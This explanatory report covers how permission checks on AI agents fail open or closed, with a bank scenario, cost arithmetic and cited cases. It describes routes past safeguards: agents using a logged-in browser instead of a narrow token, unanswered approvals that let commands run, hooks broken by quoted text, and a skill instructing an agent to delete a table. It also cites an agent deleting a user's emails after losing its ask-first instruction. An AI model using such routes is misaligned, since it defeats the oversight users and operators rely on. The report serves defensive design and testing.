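Browser agents are the biggest problem, because they can avoid the token altogether by using the customer's session. The intersection rule works out what an agent can do with one credential. If the agent can use several, its total authority is everything that any of them allows. A payee agent that has a narrow token and can also open the customer's logged-in browser can do

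{read, write} ∪ {read, write, delete, pay} = {read, write, delete, pay},

where ∪ combines the two sets. The narrow token has not reduced its authority at all.

The customer can avoid this by running the agent in a separate browser without their cookies or saved passwords. The bank can't make sure they do, but it can apply the same checks to risky actions on its website as in its API, such as requiring the customer to confirm a new payee on a registered phone.

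## What should happen when a permission check breaks?

A narrow token or a confirmation on a registered phone protects the customer only while the software that checks it works. If that software fails, the bank still has to allow or refuse each request, and the outcome may depend on a few lines of error handling that nobody reviewed as a security decision.

A check can end without a clear answer in at least five ways.

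| What happens to the check | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy service, which decides what each party may do, doesn't answer in time | The action goes ahead | The action doesn't happen, though the agent may try again |
| The code raises an error or returns an unreadable answer | The error counts as a yes | The error counts as a no |
| The list of cancelled tokens is out of date | The service accepts any token the old list doesn't mention | The service refuses tokens until it has a recent list |
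| No rule covers the action | The agent may do anything that no rule forbids | The agent may do only what a rule permits |
| The person asked to approve doesn't reply | The action goes ahead at the deadline | The request lapses at the deadline |

When no rule covers an action, no alarm will go off, because nothing has malfunctioned. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, the code editor Zed then uses the tool's default, or a global default if the tool has none. A user who sets the global default to "allow" approves most actions that nobody thought to write a rule for.

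A check can also return a clear answer too late. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had an approval step that ran only after the agent had acted, according to GitLab's *GHSA-h2w2-v7j6-xqm4* (2026). If a developer's code refused a deletion, PraisonAI would report the action as rejected even though the data was already gone.

### How OpenClaw ran commands that nobody had approved

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, can run commands on its owner's computer. The owner can list programs that it may run without asking. Listing Python is risky because `python -c` runs whatever code follows it. OpenClaw therefore has a strict setting that requires explicit approval for `python -c` commands, even if Python is on the list.

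Until April 2026, a command could get past the strict setting if nobody answered the request for approval. A fallback could let the command run once the request timed out, according to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.8* (2026), the fault's entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry classes the fault as "Not Failing Securely (Failing Open)". The likely cause is an option that lets an unanswered request through if the program is on the owner's list, even though the strict setting was meant to override that option.

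An attacker wouldn't have had to trick the owner into approving anything, because a request triggered by a hidden instruction could expire while the owner slept. OpenClaw's documentation might not have revealed the problem, since an older copy describes an unanswered request as a denial.

The developers fixed the fault in version 2026.4.8. Their advisory, reproduced in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-42423*, mentions new tests for this boundary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks that used the fault. VulnCheck scored its severity at 7.5 out of 10, assuming an attacker could exploit it over a network, while GitLab's *GHSA-q2gc-xjqw-qp89* (2026) scored it at 6.2, assuming local access.

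*Fail-Closed* (Bob, 2026) describes a broader fault in gptme, another open-source agent. Before gptme runs a command, it can ask the user's code editor for permission. In three places, its code treated any error as approval, so a timeout, a garbled reply or a dropped connection would let the command run. This was deliberate, because one of the project's automated tests passed only if an error led to approval. After the fix, errors lead to denial, and the test checks for that instead. However, gptme still allows everything if the user has never set up a permission server.

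### Why some developers choose to fail open

Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code let users add their own checks, called hooks, which are usually scripts that run before an action and can block it. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, the action goes ahead by default if a hook crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. Users can reverse this with the `failClosed` setting. Anthropic offers a similar choice, and if Claude Code sends the check to a web address, it continues by default when the check breaks.

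*Design Decisions*, the documentation for a tool that sends developers' prompts and an AI model's responses to a security scanner, defends failing open. It argues that infrastructure problems should never block a developer's work, and that scanning is "a guardrail, not a gate". That is reasonable if something else enforces the important limits, but if the scanner is a live database's only protection from an agent, an outage leaves the database exposed.

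Failing open is especially dangerous when the request can break the check. *beforeShellExecution hook*, a report on Cursor's forum, describes a hook meant to block `git push`, the command that publishes code to a shared server. The hook copied the agent's command into its reply. If the command contained quotation marks or line breaks, the reply was no longer valid, so Cursor ignored the refusal and published the code. An agent could cause this accidentally by writing a longer description of its changes. A Cursor employee agreed that failing open was "the wrong default" for security hooks.

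### What failing closed costs

Suppose the bank's permission service works 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the bank fails closed, it blocks every action that needs the check during those minutes. If an action depends on five such services that fail independently, all five are working only 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), and the bank blocks the action for about 3.6 hours a month.

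Long tasks are more likely to run into a failed check. If an agent makes 1,000 checked requests and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that they all work is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that gives up at the first failed check would therefore abandon nearly two thirds of such tasks. If it repeats each failed check once, it would abandon only about one task in 1,000. Real outages can last for minutes, though, so the agent has to wait before retrying.

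Repeating the action is riskier than repeating the check. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may not know whether an operation worked the first time. If a payment went through but the confirmation got lost, a second attempt would pay again. The bank can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and ignoring repeats.

As before, wrongly admitting a payee change costs the bank $1,000, and wrongly refusing one costs $5. If the bank receives 100,000 changes a month, about 100 arrive while the service is down. Refusing them all costs about $500. If one change in 1,000 is unauthorised, admitting them all costs $100 on average, so failing open looks cheaper. But if an attacker causes the outage or notices it, a single unauthorised change costs $1,000, which is more than the cost of refusing all 100.

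The bank could also hold the 100 requests and check them when the service is back. If waiting costs each customer $0.50, the total cost is $50, and no change takes effect unchecked.

### What trusting old permissions costs

The bank can keep working through a short outage by storing the results of recent permission checks, but it may then accept a permission that the customer has already cancelled. Suppose an agent's token has time L left when the customer cancels it, and the payee service stores each successful check for time C. If the service never checks for cancellations, it might validate the token just before the token expires and reuse that result for another C, so the token would work for up to L + C after the customer cancelled it.

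The table shows the longest delay if the token has 50 minutes left and the service remembers answers for five.

| What the payee service does | Longest use after cancellation |
|---|---|
| Never asks about cancellations, and trusts a remembered answer even after the token expires | 55 minutes |
| Never asks about cancellations, but stops when the token expires | 50 minutes |
| Asks again every five minutes, and refuses if it gets no answer | 5 minutes |
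| Asks again every five minutes, but keeps the old answer during a 30-minute outage | 35 minutes |

At one request a second, an agent could make 2,100 requests in 35 minutes.

Web browsers had this problem with the security certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browsers checked with the issuer whether a certificate had been cancelled, but accepted the certificate if they got no response. In 2012, the Google engineer Adam Langley compared this to a seat belt that snaps when you crash, because an attacker who could intercept somebody's connection could usually block the check. Google planned to remove these checks from Chrome and send browsers a list of cancelled certificates instead. The list still works when the issuer is unreachable, but it can be out of date.

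A remembered approval can also cover more than the user agreed to. PraisonAI remembered which tool a user had approved but not which command, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026). If a user approved a harmless command that lists files, the agent could then run any other command in that session without asking.

Approvals can go out of date while an action waits in a queue. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent prepares a message, but somebody withdraws approval before it is sent. The service should check permission again when it sends the message. The bank should likewise check again before it makes payee changes that it held during an outage, since the customer may have cancelled the agent's access in the meantime.

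### Which actions should continue during an outage

The bank doesn't need one default for everything. While its permission service is down, it could use rules like these:

| Action | Customer | Identified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the opening hours | Allow | Allow |
| Reading the balance | Allow if an answer from the last hour permits it | Allow if an answer from the last five minutes permits it |
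| Labelling old payments | Allow, and keep the old labels | Allow up to 20, and keep the old labels |
| Changing a payee or making a payment | Hold, or let staff confirm it by phone | Hold |
| Deleting records or giving somebody else access | Refuse | Refuse |

The bank lets reversible, low-value actions continue but suspends payments, deletions and changes to permissions. Permission changes need special care because their effects can outlast the outage. If an attacker gave another agent access during those 43 minutes, that agent could still use it the next day.

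The agent gets less access than the customer because it can do far more in 43 minutes and often loses less by waiting. If a task is urgent, the agent can hand it back to the customer. But the bank can apply the agent's column only to agents it recognises, so the rules for customers also have to stop unchecked payments.

Reading data can't always be undone. Once an agent has sent a medical record to another company, nobody can take it back, so a hospital should treat reading such records more like making a payment.

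Docker, which makes tools for running software in isolated containers, uses a similar scale for agents. It sorts commands into safe, destructive and unknown. Its "balanced" mode runs safe commands and asks before running destructive or unknown ones. Its "restricted" mode, for unattended agents, also runs safe commands but by default refuses the others without asking.

### Why the limit belongs in the service that acts

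An instruction to an AI model can stop working without producing an error, as apparently happened when Yue's agent lost the instruction to ask first. A limit that the service enforces still applies if the agent loses its instructions.

*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a staged demonstration in which a developer asked the AI agent Cursor to complete a routine task. The agent loaded a skill, a small package of instructions that a team might use for such tasks, and followed the skill's instruction to delete a table of insurance claims. The article, first published by the security company Eve Security, recommends putting a platform between the agent and the database to judge the purpose of each instruction.

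A database account without permission to delete tables would have been simpler, because it would have blocked the command without anyone having to guess the agent's intentions. Migdal's approach is more useful when an agent needs to delete some tables, because the database can't distinguish deletions that belong to the task from those that don't. But the platform is one more check that can break, and it protects nothing if the agent can reach the database another way.

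Limits attached to the agent can also stop applying when the agent runs on a different machine. If a developer saves a Cursor hook in their laptop's home folder, the hook doesn't run for Cursor's cloud agents, which can't access that folder. A limit in the database would apply to both local and cloud agents. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to set firm limits in the permission system rather than in hooks, because the filter that decides when a hook runs is only "best-effort".

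OpenClaw's approvals are a compromise. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the machine that runs a command enforces the approval rules, and if its settings differ from the agent's, the stricter ones apply. By default, that machine now refuses a command that needs approval if nobody is available to ask.

### Do people approve everything in the end?

The strongest practical objection to strict checks is that people get tired of them and may approve requests without reading them or switch the checks off. In *Proposal*, a discussion about making permission checks compulsory in the protocol that connects agents to code editors, one participant objected that having to give permission every time would frustrate people with automated workflows.

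Hospitals have had this problem for decades. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those decisions were probably right, because the alerts often didn't matter for the patient. But a clinician who correctly dismisses 50 alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

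Attackers can exploit this fatigue. In 2022, someone with an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in.

There is less evidence about AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to watching the work. The figures don't show how many harmful actions either group would have caught.

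People don't ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. They clicked through less than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing. The two browsers had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap between them.

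Asking less often is probably the best remedy. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to approved files and network addresses cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Zhou and Zhang describe Prudentia, a system that helps an agent choose a plan needing fewer approvals, and Janus, which applies the user's standing rules before asking about anything new.

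Designers can also make careless approval harder. Charm's *Friday patch* announced that the company's coding agent, Crush, would ignore key presses for up to 350 milliseconds after a permission request appears, so that someone typing doesn't answer by accident. After attacks like the one on Uber, Microsoft began requiring users to type a number from the login screen into their phones. A contractor who hadn't started the login could then approve it only if the attacker gave them the number and persuaded them to enter it.

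Approval fatigue is a reason not to ask people for approval too often, but a system can fail closed without asking anyone. During an outage, for example, the bank can hold a payee change. Too many refusals may still lead people to switch checks off, but Bob argues that if a permission system fails that often, its developers should make it more reliable.

*Agent Shell hard-locks*, a bug report by a user called jsolly, describes a 2026 fault in Cursor that prevented hooks from starting. Because jsolly had set the hooks to fail closed, Cursor blocked the agent's commands, although the agent could still edit files. The error appeared 163 times in one log. Both jsolly and a Cursor employee wanted to keep the fail-closed setting on, and Cursor later fixed the causes. But somebody who writes such a detailed report probably cares more about the check than most users do, and others may have switched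 the setting off.

A participant in the *Proposal* discussion suggested a compromise for automated workflows. Software wouldn't have to ask a person each time, but it would have to record a permission decision for every high-impact action. An investigator could then tell whether a policy had allowed an action or nothing had checked it.

### Recovering from a false admission

Even a good check will sometimes let a harmful action through, so the service also needs a way to undo it.

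Delayed deletion works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Railway now waits 48 hours before it erases a customer's storage. If an agent deleted a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, the delay would already have expired. A business that closes at weekends would need a delay of at least three days, or an alert that reaches somebody at home. The agent's credential must also not let it shorten the delay or empty the bin.

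Backups need a separate credential for the same reason. If the token that can delete a database can also delete its backups, one mistaken command can destroy both. A safer backup system lets the live service add copies but not remove them. Backup frequency also matters, because a company that backs up once a day can lose up to a day's work.

Companies should practise restoring their backups too. After an engineer deleted GitLab's live data in 2017, the company discovered that its regular database backups had been failing. Nobody had known because its mail system had rejected the warning emails.

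If a broken check blocks something urgent, staff may need emergency access that bypasses it. At the bank, two named employees acting together could unlock one customer's account for 30 minutes. The system would alert a manager and record every action in a log that neither employee could edit. This access shouldn't depend on the service that has failed. Agents shouldn't be able to use it, because an agent that was refused might treat it as another way to finish its task.

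Facebook needed such access in October 2021, when a maintenance command disconnected its data centres and took its services offline for about six hours. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug made it fail open and let the command through. The outage also disabled many of the tools that engineers would normally have used for repairs, and strict physical security, which was still working, slowed down the people sent to the data centres.

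OpenClaw has an emergency command that skips approvals, but it works only if the machine that runs the agent's commands already permits this. If that machine's settings require approval every time, the agent still has to ask. The owner therefore has to decide before an emergency whether to allow the emergency command.

### Testing a default by switching off the check

Deliberately breaking a permission check is the most direct way to find out what a system does when one fails. The bank could create a test customer with a harmless payee, turn off the permission service and have an agent try to change the account number. Bob recommends a similar test, in which developers shut down the permission server while an agent is running and see whether the agent stops.

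One such test isn't enough, because software may handle a missing answer differently from a bad one. The bank should also test what happens when the service responds too slowly, returns an error, sends an unreadable reply or uses an old list of cancelled tokens, when the rule for an action is missing, and when a request for approval expires unanswered. For each fault, it should try one action that should still work, such as reading the opening hours, and one that should be blocked.

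Testers need to check the payee list as well as the response, because a system can report that it rejected an action it had already carried out, as PraisonAI did. They should also confirm that the fault occurred, since a request that used a cached answer might never have reached the disabled service.

The test should send requests the same way the real system does. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a Cursor user on Windows found that a hook blocked a command in a manual test but allowed it in real use. Cursor had added an invisible character to the start of the real request, which the script couldn't read, and the script's error handling returned "allow". Setting Cursor to fail closed doesn't reliably help in such a case, because Cursor receives a normal approval from the hook.

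After the service recovers, testers should check what happens to held requests. If the customer cancelled the agent's access during the outage, the bank should reject the agent's held payee change. If thousands of agents retry at once, the service also has to handle the load without failing again.

The bank should repeat these tests after software updates, because a new version can change the default. *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* reports that a Cursor version from May 2026 blocked actions when a hook returned an empty answer, which earlier versions had treated as permission. The change was safer, but it disrupted a user whose hook relied on the old behaviour.
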